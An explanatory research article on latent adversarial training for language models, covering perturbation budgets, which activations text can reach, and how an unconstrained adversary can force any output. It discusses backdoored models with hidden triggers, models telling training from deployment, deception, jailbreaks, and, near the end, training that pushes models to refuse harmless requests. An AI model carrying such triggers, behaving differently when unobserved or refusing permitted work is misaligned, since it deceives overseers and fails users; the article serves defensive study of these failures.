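# Off-manifold activations and the strength of latent adversaries

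## Training a model against changes to its internal state

Latent adversarial training (LAT) is a method for making neural networks behave well in situations their developers did not foresee. While the network processes an ordinary input, a latent adversary alters the network's activations to make the output as bad as possible. The developers then train the network to behave well despite the alteration. They hope it will then also withstand undiscovered inputs that would have caused the same failure.

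Deciding how much the adversary may change is difficult. An adversary with too little freedom misses failures that real inputs can cause, but one with too much can put the network into internal states that no input would produce (loosely called off-manifold in the literature) and force any output.

### Layers, activations and gradients

A neural network takes an input, such as a photograph, as a list of numbers and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer uses its own stored numbers, called weights, to compute a new list from the one it receives, and passes the result to the next layer. The list that an inner layer produces for a given input is called an activation, or latent state, where "latent" only means that it sits between input and output. An activation with four thousand numbers, for example, can also be treated as a point in a space of four thousand dimensions and moved some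 distance in some direction.

Most language models are transformers, networks that process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model first looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, called its embedding. Each layer then adds its output to the vector at each token position, and this running sum is called the residual stream. Anything an adversary adds to it at an early layer stays in the sum unless later layers cancel it. After the last layer, the model turns the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

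Training uses a loss, which measures how bad an output is. For a language model, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the desired text. It is zero when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability falls. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each weight, showing how fast the loss changes as that weight increases. A training step moves all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

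The same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations. Training holds the input fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss, while an attack on the activations holds the weights fixed and changes an activation to raise it.

### From input attacks to latent attacks

Ordinary adversarial training, as Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, describe it, uses an adversary to generate examples to train on, with the aim of better worst-case performance. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, write down both this method and its latent counterpart. They cut the network in two at some layer. The first part, f, turns an input x into an activation, and the second part, g, turns the activation into an output. With θ for all the weights,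 y for the desired output, L for the loss and δ for the change that the adversary makes, ordinary adversarial training solves

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i+\delta_i)),\ y_i\big)$$

In the inner maximization, the adversary looks for the change δ to the input of each training example i that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, the developer looks for the weights that make the total of these worst losses as small as possible. The condition under "max" is the perturbation budget, which limits the size of δ to at most ε. The value of p determines how size is measured, and a common choice is p = 2, the ordinary length of a vector (the square root of the sum of its squared entries).

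The latent version moves δ out of one bracket:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \sum_i\ \max_{\|\delta_i\|_p \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\ y_i\big)$$

The adversary now leaves the input unchanged and adds δ to the output of f. A change to the input can only lead to activations that f can produce, but δ can point in any direction, so the adversary is no longer limited to those activations.

Both formulas describe an untargeted attack: any departure from the desired output counts, so long as it raises the loss. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, use a targeted attack instead, in which the adversary picks a specific bad output ỹ and minimises the loss towards it:

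$$\min_{\|\delta_i\|_2 \le \epsilon}\ L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\ \tilde{y}_i\big)$$

When a user asks a model for bomb-making instructions, the desired output is a refusal. An untargeted adversary can succeed by making the model produce gibberish, while a targeted one has to push the model towards giving the instructions, which is the failure people worry about. Sheshadri and colleagues compared training against each kind of adversary on Llama-3 8B, an open language model from Meta. Against most jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals), untargeted training did about as well as targeted training or slightly worse. It did much worse against attacks that write the opening words of a compliant answer for the model, and against attacks that use gradients to search for a string of tokens to append to the request.

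### One training step

Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network. The usual approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated gradient steps on δ and pulls δ back inside the budget after each one. In the targeted jailbreak experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues, every example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal c and a harmful answer r. For one example and one attacked layer, a training step goes like this:

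1. Run the first part of the model on the request to get the activation f(x), and start δ at zero or at a small random value.
2. Run the second part on f(x) + δ and compute the attack loss, −log P(r) − log(1 − P(c)). It is low when the harmful answer is likely and the refusal unlikely.
3. Take the gradient of this loss with respect to δ, keeping the weights fixed, and move δ a little way downhill.
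4. If δ is now longer than ε, shrink it to length ε without changing its direction. Go back to the second step, for a set number of rounds.
5. Freeze δ and compute the defence loss, which is the attack loss with r and c exchanged. Add a loss on harmless requests, where no perturbation is present, and move the weights downhill on the sum.

For example, suppose that the activation has two numbers and that ε is 1. A gradient step brings δ to (1.2, 1.6), which has length 2. Projection halves it to (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1, and the next gradient step starts from there. Because the gradient changes as δ moves, later rounds can turn δ in a quite different direction while its length stays at 1, but δ is not guaranteed to end at the worst point.

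The adversary changes the residual stream only at the token positions of the request, not those of the answer, because the adversary and the model are optimised towards different answers. The last step includes harmless requests to preserve ordinary ability, since without them a model could lower its defence loss by refusing everything. For these requests, the team used either standard training on good answers or a penalty for drifting from the original model's predictions.

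### Failures whose triggers are hard to construct

One reason to attack a model's internal state, even when the aim is good behaviour on inputs, is practical. Text consists of discrete tokens, so a word can't be adjusted in small steps along a gradient, and searching for harmful strings is slow. In the comparison by Sheshadri and colleagues, R2D2, a defence that trains on such strings, needed 6,558 times as many passes through the network as plain refusal training. Their method, which combines latent attacks with attacks on the token embeddings, needed nine times as many as plain refusal training, and on Llama-2 7B it did as well or better on all but one measure.

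The other, more fundamental reason is that some failures have triggers that an adversary cannot construct, even with faster computers. Hubinger (2019), in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, discusses an example that he credits to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher. In it, a model behaves well unless its input contains the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a very large number that nobody had factored when Hubinger wrote. The model can easily check for the factors by multiplication, but an adversary would have to factor the number to trigger the bad behaviour, so adversarial training on inputs will practically never find the failure. Yet someone may publish the factors one day, and the model would then misbehave in use.

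The cryptographic example is a clear-cut case of a problem that arises whenever a condition is easier to check than to bring about. Hubinger's more ordinary example is the date, which a model trained on a lot of web text could use to tell training from deployment. Backdoors are another example. They are planted behaviours that appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, and a developer who does not know the trigger is unlikely to type it.

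Christiano's remedy was to relax the adversary's job. Instead of a concrete input, the adversary may offer a pseudo-input, some description of a situation in which the model would behave unacceptably. Hubinger quotes two conditions that any such scheme should meet:

- If there is a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, the adversary can easily find it.
- It remains "easy enough" for the model never to behave unacceptably on any pseudo-input.

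Every pseudo-input added to the permitted set makes the adversary's task easier but the model's harder. Hubinger would allow "an input that contains X" but not a distribution over inputs that would make the model want to kill everyone, because that description already contains the failure and no model could be safe against it.

"Unacceptable" is narrower here than "wrong". On Hubinger's account, an honest mistake is acceptable, and so is doing nothing interesting. The LAT objective is stricter because it rewards only the desired output y, even under attack. A model that responds to a perturbed activation with harmless nonsense satisfies Christiano's condition but still incurs a loss.

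### The Agent and the Surgeon

One way to make the adversary's task easier is to let it change activations. Adam Jermyn's *Latent Adversarial Training* (2022) proposes this for language models and other systems that might learn to deceive. He calls the model in training the Agent and its adversary the Surgeon. The Agent processes an input and produces a latent state and an output. The Surgeon, which has full access to both, searches for a change to the latent state that makes the Agent perform badly. Training then updates the Agent, treating the change as a constant.

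In the cryptographic example, the Surgeon can trigger the bad behavior without factoring anything. If the Agent behaves badly on seeing the solution, something inside it must act like a switch that records whether the solution has appeared, and the Surgeon only has to flip it. Jermyn likens this to intrusive thoughts. The Surgeon can put the idea of hurting people into the Agent while the input is benign, and training then builds safeguards against acting on it.

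Jermyn wanted the Surgeon to be simple. It could follow gradients, or try random changes and keep the harmful ones, much as a fuzzer feeds a program odd data to make it crash. A large neural network in that role might have aims of its own and could, in the worst case, teach the Agent to deceive people.

Jermyn also thought that the method works too well if the Surgeon is unconstrained, because a large enough shift near the output makes a model print any word. He suggested limiting where the Surgeon may operate and how much it may change, perhaps loosening the limits as the Agent improves. But limits that are too tight would stop the Surgeon from doing its job, and the Agent's own structure could have the same effect. If the Agent's calculations were scrambled, as if encrypted, a constrained Surgeon might find no change that works. Jermyn therefore proposed starting before deception has taken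 hold, and he considered the method useless afterwards. In the comments, one reader asked whether the training might itself push the Agent towards scrambled internals, as an easy way to resist the Surgeon. The reply was that it does push towards internals that are harder to attack, but that this would hopefully mean real robustness.

Jermyn expected an overly strong Surgeon to be easy to notice, since the Agent would do badly every time. A weak Surgeon can't be identified from the training curve, which looks the same whether the Surgeon keeps losing because the Agent is safe or because the Surgeon cannot reach the switch.

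### What the perturbation stands for

Casper and colleagues use latent perturbations to stand in for inputs that the developers failed to foresee, such as backdoor triggers, jailbreaks and new kinds of attack. They say explicitly that resistance to the perturbations is not their final goal, and that they are not concerned with attackers who have access to activations, which someone typing into a chatbot does not have. Whether the training works therefore depends on how the model handles inputs, which is what they tested.

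Researchers planted eight backdoors in an image classifier, retrained it on clean pictures, and then tested it with the triggers and with 18 attack methods not used in training. Compared with ordinary adversarial training, the latent method gave a 68 per cent greater improvement in the trade-off between normal accuracy and robustness to the new attacks. The figure was also 68 per cent for backdoors triggered by a patch, but only 1.5 per cent for those triggered by a natural feature of the picture. With language models the results were mixed. On one of two datasets, training against attacks on the token embeddings removed backdoors better than training against attacks deeper in the network, and some settings of either method strengthened the backdoor.

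Targeted attacks did better. Sheshadri and colleagues trained five language models that had backdoors, without using the triggers and with only a rough idea of the harmful behaviour. A separate model scored the answers for safety. For the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice", standard preference training (which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers) only raised the score in the trigger's presence from −4.59 to −4.34. Adding latent attacks raised it to 0.00, a large gain given that the perturbations never contained the trigger. However, the same model scored 3.95 when the trigger was absent, so a good part of the backdoor's effect survived.

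Because the perturbation is only a stand-in, an adversary can be too weak or too strong. It is too weak if its δ cannot move the activation to a harmful state that some real input would cause. The training loss then falls while the failure stays in the model, which violates the condition that failures be easy to find. An adversary is too strong if its δ can overwrite whatever f computed and determine the output. No choice of weights then gives good behaviour, which violates the condition that good behaviour stay feasible, and training keeps altering the model to meet an impossible requirement. A single ε can produce both errors at once, because the same distance may be far too large in one direction of activation space and too small in another.

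## Which internal states an input can produce

A latent adversary can produce activations that no text input can. How much this matters depends on which activations text can produce and how a model behaves on the others.

For a language model, the input is a string of tokens s, and the activation f(s) has one vector for each token position. The reachable set at the attacked layer is

$$R=\{\,f(s)\;:\;s\ \text{is a string of at most}\ K\ \text{tokens}\,\}$$

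where K is the length of the longest text that the model accepts. A state in R is reachable, and every other state is unreachable.

### Counting the reachable states

The language model Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are 32,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁵, strings of ten tokens, and at most that many reachable states of that length. Its residual stream has 4,096 numbers at each position, or 40,960 for ten positions. A finite set of points has no volume in a continuous space of 40,960 dimensions, so in exact arithmetic, a perturbation drawn at random has no chance of landing on a reachable state.

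Strings can reach only a tiny fraction of the possible internal states, even by a coarse measure. If we record only the sign of each of the 40,960 numbers, there are 2⁴⁰⁹⁶⁰ possible sign patterns, about 10¹²³³⁰, and the strings can produce at most 10⁴⁵ of them. Longer strings widen the gap, because each extra token multiplies the number of strings by about 2¹⁵ and the number of sign patterns by 2⁴⁰⁹⁶.

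If the adversary changes only one position, however, there are more strings of 274 tokens than possible records, because the 4,096 signs at that position allow only about 10¹²³³. Counting cannot show whether those strings are spread over most of the space or concentrated in a small part of it, because that depends on how the network processes them.

Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, prove a related result for activation steering, in which a researcher adds a fixed vector to a model's activations to change its behaviour. With a random vector, the probability that a steered state equals the state of any real prompt is zero. The result also holds for the vector researchers usually use, which is the average activation on one set of prompts minus the average on another. A researcher could choose a vector that makes the steered state match a given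 prompt's state at one position, but the two states would then almost surely differ at the next.

All these results concern whether an input can produce a state exactly. Even moving an activation by a billionth of its length makes it unreachable, though no one would expect the model to behave differently. Restricting latent adversarial training to reachable states would turn it back into a search over strings, which the method was meant to avoid. It is more useful to ask whether a perturbed state is near a reachable one and whether the later layers process the two similarly.

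### Why text leaves most of the space empty

Casper and colleagues argue in a footnote that real inputs cannot produce every latent state because the mappings from layer to layer are "not typically surjective". A function is surjective if every point in its output space is the output for some input. Their conclusion is right for language models, but their reason is wrong for the usual kind of transformer.

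Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, show why. In most current transformers, a layer first normalises its input x, which means rescaling it to a standard size. It then computes a vector h(x) from the normalised version and adds that to the original x. Since the normalised vector has a limited size, h(x) never exceeds some length M, however large x is. To produce a chosen output y, one needs an input x for which

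$$x+h(x)=y,\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad x=y-h(x)$$

If x lies within a distance of ‖y‖ + M + 1 from the origin, so does y − h(x). The continuous map x ↦ y − h(x) therefore sends this closed ball into itself, and by Brouwer's theorem it has at least one fixed point. That point satisfies x + h(x) = y, so it is the required input. In one dimension, for example, x + sin x is continuous and runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it takes every value in between. The argument also works for all positions of a sequence at once, and a stack of surjective layers is itself surjective.

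Other designs do have the kind of gaps that Casper and colleagues describe. Attention without the normalisation and the added x is not surjective in general, and neither is a plain two-layer network. For example, if the network uses ReLU, a common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, and all the weights after it are positive, the output can't fall below a fixed value. But Llama-2, the language model that Casper and colleagues used for text generation, has the surjective design.

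Jiang and Haghtalab also tested their theory on GPT-2. They chose 20 sentences from newspaper articles published years after GPT-2 was trained and 25 strings of random words, then used gradient descent to look for input vectors that would make the last layer produce each of them. They succeeded with all 45, at about ten seconds per token. The input vectors could take any value, whereas a user can only supply vectors that belong to tokens. Jiang and Haghtalab note that their theorems do not cover ordinary prompts.

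The unreachable states of such a model therefore exist because text is discrete. The layers could produce any of them if the embeddings could vary freely. In an embedding-space attack, the adversary perturbs the token embeddings and leaves the later layers alone. Without a budget, it can produce every state at every later layer, including all those that no text produces, so leaving the later layers alone does not by itself keep the adversary close to real inputs.

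The counting argument gives only an upper limit, because many strings might share one state. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that this almost never happens. A function is injective if different inputs always give different outputs. For any two different strings, the proof treats the squared distance between their final states at the last token as a function of the model's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Some weights give the two strings different states, which rules out the first case, so randomly chosen starting weights also give them different states with probability one. Training by gradient descent preserves this property.

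The team then looked for exceptions in trained models. They took 100,000 prompts from text and code collections and compared the last-token states of all pairs, about five billion, and no two were identical. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance between two states was 0.001 after the first layer, 0.129 after the middle layer and 0.620 after the last. For two smaller models, GPT-2 Small and Gemma3-1B, they also took the ten prompts with the closest states and added every possible next token to each. They found no identical states among the resulting pairs, more than 343 billion per model.

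The two theorems are compatible because they concern different sets of inputs. Given all possible input vectors, a stack of layers can produce every point in the space, although some components, such as normalisation, map different vectors to the same output. Token strings are only isolated points among those inputs. The layers map different strings to different points, and the points in between come from sequences of embeddings that don't correspond to any text.

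Injectivity also makes it possible to recover a prompt from its activations. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position, so a program can try candidates for the first token until the state matches, then go on to the second. Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts from GPT-2 Small this way. They also prove that the procedure tolerates noise if the noise at each position is less than half the smallest distance between the states of any two candidate tokens. In a test with two larger models, they corrupted the states by rounding the weights to four bits and still recovered all 50 prompts. A slightly wrong state can thus still identify the text it came from, which is one precise sense of being near a reachable state.

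### Unreachable, atypical and inconsistent states

An internal state can be "off-manifold" in at least three ways. An unreachable state is one that no input produces. An atypical state is far from the states that a reference set of inputs produces, such as a million ordinary web pages. An internally inconsistent state combines features that never occur together in any input.

To illustrate the differences, suppose an activation has three numbers. The first is 1 when the text is in English, the second is 1 when it is in French, and the third is 1 when the text contains a secret trigger. Every text is in exactly one language, and the reference set contains no triggers. Ordinary English text gives the state (1, 0, 0).

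| State | Meaning | Reachable | Typical | Consistent | Distance from (1, 0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.97, 0, 0) | English, slightly weakened | No | Yes | Yes | 0.03 |
| (1, 0, 1) | English with the trigger | Yes | No | Yes | 1 |
| (1, 1, 0) | English and French at once | No | No | No | 1 |

The weakened English state is unreachable, but nobody needs to worry about it. The adversary should find the trigger state, because someone could type the trigger. But that state is as far from ordinary English text as the state that is in two languages at once, so a budget that allows one also allows the other. Checking against the reference set doesn't separate them, since neither state appears there. To tell them apart, a developer would have to know that some text contains the trigger while no text is in two languages at once, and with a real backdoor the developer doesn't know this.

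Checking one number at a time does not reveal the inconsistent state, because 1 is a normal value for both languages. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) give a geometric version of this in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. If the natural states fill a disc of radius 1, then (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both natural. Combining the first number of (1, 0) with the second number of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc because it is √2 from the centre. They prove that mixing coordinates in this way can lead outside any shape except a box whose sides are parallel to the axes.

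They also built a small network to show what an inconsistent state can do. Its activation has four numbers, and one unit in the next layer computes

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(h_1+h_2-h_3-h_4)$$

Natural inputs of class A give the states (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and those of class B give (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The sum in the brackets is never positive for these four states, so the silent unit stays at zero on all natural inputs. Subtracting the average B state from the average A state gives (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), and adding this difference to the first B state gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5). The silent unit then rises to 0.5, and the network's answer changes from B to A, although the two units that normally indicate class A remain at zero.

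The added vector switched on a path that no natural input uses, but anyone who looked only at the answer would conclude that it had made the input look like class A to the network. In latent adversarial training, an attack that succeeded this way would make the developer repair a path that real inputs never activate. Grant and colleagues also extended the example so that the altered state gives the answer A in some contexts but a third answer, C, in others where no natural state would give C. A perturbation that looks harmless in one test may therefore not be harmless in other contexts.

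Some changes to an activation do not affect the model's output. If the next step multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, and Wv = 0, then W(h + v) = Wh, so adding v does not change the result of that step. A later layer that reads the same residual stream may still respond to v, so the change is harmless only if v is irrelevant to all the remaining layers. Such a v can be very long and take the state far from any reachable one without affecting the output. Distance alone is therefore a poor guide to whether a model will process two states alike.

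### States that researchers' own interventions produce

Interpretability researchers, who study how networks compute, often alter part of an activation and observe how the output changes. A latent attack does the same thing to make the model fail. Grant and colleagues examined three common methods: adding an average difference between two groups of activations, replacing activations with approximate reconstructions from learned features, and transferring a learned part of one activation into another. They compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one cloud of points into another. With all three methods, the altered states were further from the natural ones than samples of natural states were from each other, even though the methods are known to change behaviour accurately.

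In a synthetic task with ten classes, the team then compared two ways of learning which part of an activation to transfer. One was trained only for correct outputs, while the other was designed to keep the altered states close to natural ones. Both were correct more than 99 per cent of the time, but the earth mover's distance was 0.032 for the first and 0.007 for the second. When the team applied the learned interventions to new classes, accuracy was lower where the distance had been larger, and the distance accounted for 73 per cent of the variation. Only the internal states, and not the original outputs, predicted which intervention would fail on the new classes. The networks were tiny and the activations artificial, so the 73 per cent figure will not carry over to a language model.

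### Plateaus between real states

Several teams have measured what happens in language models as an activation moves away from a real one. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, moved it in a straight line towards the activation of another prompt. They took the residual stream after the first layer, at the last token, for prompts A and B, and replaced it with

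$$A+\alpha\,(B-A)$$

for 50 values of α from 0 to 1. The remaining layers then ran as usual on prompt A, and the team recorded how far the output vector had moved from its original place. Almost all the states along the line are unreachable. If the model responded in proportion to the change, the output would move steadily.

Researchers moved a model's residual stream activations gradually from those of one prompt to those of another and measured how the output changed. Between "The house at the end of the street was very" and the same words ending in "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Between two prompts that differed only in whether a cloud of "mist" or of "dust" came out of a book, the output changed at an almost constant rate. The researchers concluded that the residual stream contains stable regions, within which small changes have little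 effect, and that prompts with different meanings tend to lie in different regions.

They repeated the measurement with 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books, on models of 0.5 to 7 billion weights from two families, OLMo (from the Allen Institute for AI) and Qwen2 (from Alibaba). The jump was sharper in larger models and grew sharper during training, while models with random weights gave an almost straight line. This suggests that models learn to process states near a real state as if they were that state. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models but not in Google's Gemma. In one Qwen2 model, the jump was weaker but still clear when they made the change after the seventh layer.

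Because of the plateaus, many of a latent adversary's small perturbations achieve nothing, but a little extra distance just past a boundary can change the output a great deal. The plateaus do not give a safe distance, however. Janiak and colleagues moved activations towards those of other prompts, without choosing those prompts to cause harm. An adversary with gradients looks for the nearest boundary, which may be much closer than the one halfway to an unrelated prompt.

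Moving an activation along a straight line can also produce outputs unlike anything the model normally produces. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) compares this with moving the activation along a surface fitted to real activations, on questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. Moving along the surface gave outputs closer to those of the undisturbed model. The theory in *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes that the later layers become less reliable the further steering pushes a state from such a surface. If the plateaus are typical, reliability changes little inside a region and drops steeply at its edge.

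### Real states and statistical imitations

A developer might hope to recognise a realistic state by its statistics, such as the average of each number and the way the numbers vary together (their covariances). Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, tested whether states with the right statistics behave like real ones. They produced artificial activations of increasing realism for Llama, OLMo and Qwen models with 7 to 8 billion weights. The crudest had a random direction and a realistic length. Others took each number from a different real activation. The most realistic came from a normal distribution with the same averages and covariances as real activations.

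To see how a model processed each state, the researchers rotated the state's vector through a full circle in a random direction, keeping its length fixed, and measured how much the next layers lengthened it at each angle. Real activations lay in a broad basin of moderate growth with steep growth on either side, often on a small peak inside the basin. Activations with a random direction lay outside the basin. The two better imitations lay inside it but not on the peak, and at many layers they shrank where real activations grew.

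A simple threshold on growth could separate real activations from the most realistic imitations. At the best layer, the probability that a randomly chosen real activation scored higher than a randomly chosen artificial one was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo, compared with 0.5 for guesswork. The model can therefore process a state differently from real ones even when the state's averages and covariances are typical. Methods that confine the adversary to statistically typical states may still allow such states.

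As the artificial activations passed through more layers, their growth gradually approached the normal rate. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as error correction, in which the layers move an abnormal state back towards the normal region. The evidence is indirect, and a state that grows at the normal rate again may have returned to the region of real activations but still carry the wrong content.

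Real activations also occupy separate basins. The team drew circles through pairs of activations and measured how quickly the output of several layers moved as the angle changed. Between two real activations, the speed rose to a peak, forming a barrier that pushed the two sides apart, whereas two artificial activations usually shared a single basin. The barrier's height distinguished real pairs from artificial pairs with a score of 0.938 to 0.996, depending on the model. In some of these experiments, the team removed the preceding text to isolate the layers' effect on a single position, but the growth patterns were similar when the text was restored.

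Researchers found two basins in Llama 3 8B Instruct along the direction associated with refusal. Activations from refusals fell into one and activations from compliant answers into the other. Pushing the activation at just one token into the refusal basin made the model refuse a harmless request. The argument of Mishra and colleagues implies that almost certainly no input can produce the pushed state, but it lies in the same basin as states that real requests produce and also causes refusal.

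Mishra and colleagues correctly conclude that successful steering does not show that a prompt could cause the same behaviour. But their theorem only rules out a prompt that produces exactly the same internal state. A prompt that produces a different state in the same basin could have the same effect, and if that effect is harmful, latent adversarial training should remove it.

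## How a strong adversary can force any output

Suppose a developer wants a language model never to write the word "kill". As Jermyn points out in *Latent Adversarial Training*, an adversary that can alter the last layer can always make the model write it by shifting the activation far enough towards that word. The attack works even on a model with no harmful tendencies, and the shift can be quite small.

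### The shortest push at the last layer

After the last layer, the model has an activation h from which it chooses the next token. It gives each token t a score u_t · h, where u_t is a list of weights called the token's output vector, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. The token with the highest score is the most probable. Suppose that token a leads token b by the margin

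$$m=(u_a-u_b)\cdot h$$

Adding δ to h reduces this lead by (u_b − u_a) · δ. For a δ of given length, the reduction is greatest when δ points in the direction of u_b − u_a, and it then equals the length of δ times the length of u_b − u_a. The shortest push that brings b level with a therefore has length

$$\|\delta\|_{\min}=\frac{m}{\|u_b-u_a\|}$$

and anything longer in that direction puts b ahead.

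For example, a margin of 8 makes a about 3,000 times as probable as b, since e⁸ ≈ 2,981. If the difference between the output vectors has length 2, a push of length 4 cancels this lead. For an activation of length 100, that is a change of 4 per cent. In 4,096 dimensions, about 1/64 of a random vector's length typically lies along any chosen direction, so a random push would need a length of about 256, even if it happened to favour b over a.

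This calculation ignores the final normalisation, which in many models divides h by a measure of its size before the tokens are scored. Dividing all the scores by the same positive number does not change their order, so the result still holds if m is the margin before the division. Token b may also need a longer push to overtake tokens other than a.

Training can make the required push longer, but it can't make the attack impossible. If training triples the margin to 24, the adversary needs a push of length 12. As long as two tokens have different output vectors, some finite push reverses their ranking.

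### How much text one position can dictate

Controlling the last layer at one position determines only one token. An attack on an early layer can determine many, because the model attends to the altered position each time it predicts a token. Fort (2023) measured how many in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, testing eight models with 33 million to 2.8 billion weights: five Pythia models from the research group EleutherAI, two Phi models from Microsoft, and a small model trained on simple stories.

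In each trial, he chose a string of random tokens as the context and another as the target. He then added a perturbation to the embeddings of the first a tokens of the context and adjusted it by gradient descent, usually for 300 steps, to make the model continue with the target. He set no limit on the perturbation's size. The longest target that he could force about half the time, t_max, grew in proportion to the number of attacked positions:

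$$t_{\max}=\kappa a$$

The constant κ was 24 for the smallest Pythia model and 128 for the one with 1.4 billion weights, so changing the vector at a single position in the larger model could dictate more than a hundred random tokens. The altered position could also be far from the target. In the smallest model, the attack was as strong with 100 random tokens in between as with none, and with 2,000 in between, one position still determined about eight tokens.

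Fort explains the law by counting bits. An activation of d numbers, each stored with p bits, contains dp bits, while a token from a vocabulary of size V is worth log₂V bits. If the adversary has to control χ bits of the activation for every bit of text, then

$$\kappa=\frac{dp}{\chi\,\log_2 V}$$

He calls χ the attack resistance. For 2,048 numbers of 16 bits each, a vocabulary of 50,000 and a resistance of 20, the formula gives 32,768 / (20 × 15.6), or about 105 tokens per position. The Pythia model with 1.4 billion weights has almost exactly these dimensions, and its measured κ of 128 corresponds to a resistance of about 16.

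Across the Pythia family, the resistance stayed between 15 and 25, although the largest model has forty times as many weights as the smallest. Phi-1, however, has a resistance of 49. Its activations are the same size as those of the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, but a position controls only a third as many tokens as in that model. These figures assume that the models use all 16 bits of each number. Fort thinks they probably use fewer, which would make the true resistance lower.

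Attacks on text are far weaker than attacks on activations. In the smallest Pythia model, Fort replaced context tokens one by one, trying the whole vocabulary each time and keeping the best candidate. He needed about eight replacements to force a single output token, which makes each attacked position some 200 times less powerful than in the activation attack. But a token contains very few bits, and the text attack used them more efficiently, needing about 8 input bits per output bit instead of 22. Fort's explanation is that the model was trained on tokens and never on arbitrary vectors. A latent adversary's power therefore comes mostly from being able to set more bits than any user typing text can.

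Newer models are easier to control in this way. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) put one adjustable vector in front of a text, kept the model's weights fixed, and optimised the vector for up to 5,000 steps to make the model reproduce the text. They counted a success if the model predicted more than 99 per cent of the tokens correctly, given the correct tokens before each one. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for 1,568 tokens from a book, or for 792 tokens of randomly chosen words. The result was the same for fan fiction published after the model's release, which it could not have memorised in training. Capacity grew almost in proportion to the number of vectors, and the smaller Llama-3.2-1B reproduced 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors.

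Fort's formula can be applied to their random-word results by counting only the tokens that the model could not predict without the vector. This gives a resistance of about 14.5 for the 1.4-billion-weight Pythia model, close to Fort's value, but only about 6 for Llama-3.1-8B. The comparison with Fort is rough because the number of steps and the criterion for success differ, but the Pythia and Llama results come from the same procedure. Kuratov and colleagues suggest that better-trained models use more of an input vector's capacity.

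### Dictating an answer and triggering one

In these experiments, the vector contained 792 random words in coded form, and Llama decoded them. This doesn't show that Llama has a disposition to recite those words. An adversary can obtain a harmful answer in the same way. In Llama-3.1-8B, one free vector can make up for about 4,900 bits of a text's improbability. Book prose has about 3 bits of improbability per token under this model. At that rate, a harmful answer of 300 tokens has about 900 bits, less than a fifth of what the vector can make up for. An adversary that optimises for this answer could therefore get it from a model that would never write anything similar in response to a prompt.

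With a backdoor, by contrast, the adversary might change a single number and get the model to write a detailed plan for a cyberattack that the adversary never specified. The plan must have come from the model, so the attack has revealed something about it. A successful attack reveals less about the model when the perturbation itself determines more of the output.

Fort's experiments suggest a way to tell the two cases apart. When he required one perturbation to force n different targets after n different contexts, the number of tokens it could force per target fell to κa/n. With κ = 128 and one attacked position, a perturbation that has to work for 1,000 requests can force only about an eighth of a token for each. If a single fixed perturbation produces a fitting harmful answer to all 1,000, the model must be supplying most of the content. The usual latent adversary does not face this requirement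 because it calculates a new perturbation for every training example, which makes it easiest to force a particular output.

Kuratov and colleagues optimised several free vectors to produce each text, starting from different random points. Two vectors for the same text were often no more alike in direction than vectors for different texts. In every case the team examined, some points on the straight line between two vectors for the same text produced errors. Real activations, by contrast, tend to lie in regions where small changes have little effect. Training a model to resist one dictated answer may therefore leave many other perturbations that produce it.

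### Training when the adversary always wins

A budget can be so large that no setting of the later layers satisfies the training objective. Take a request for a bomb and a request for a cake recipe with the same number of tokens, and let ε be at least as large as the distance between their activations at the attacked layer. The adversary can then choose

$$\delta=h_{\text{cake}}-h_{\text{bomb}}$$

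and turn the state of the bomb request into exactly that of the cake request. From there on, the model computes the same probabilities for the first word of its reply in both cases. The defence loss demands that this word begin a refusal, while the loss on harmless requests demands that it begin a recipe. If the refusal gets probability p, the recipe gets at most 1 − p, and the two losses add up to at least

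$$-\log p-\log(1-p)\;\ge\;2\log 2\approx 1.39$$

The minimum is at p = ½, where the model is as likely to refuse the cake request as to answer it. Training the later layers better can't reduce this sum, so making the model resist an impossible attack also makes it refuse harmless requests. Only the earlier layers can help, by moving the two states further apart than ε. They can do this by representing the requests more distinctly, or simply by making all activations longer, so that a fixed ε matters less.

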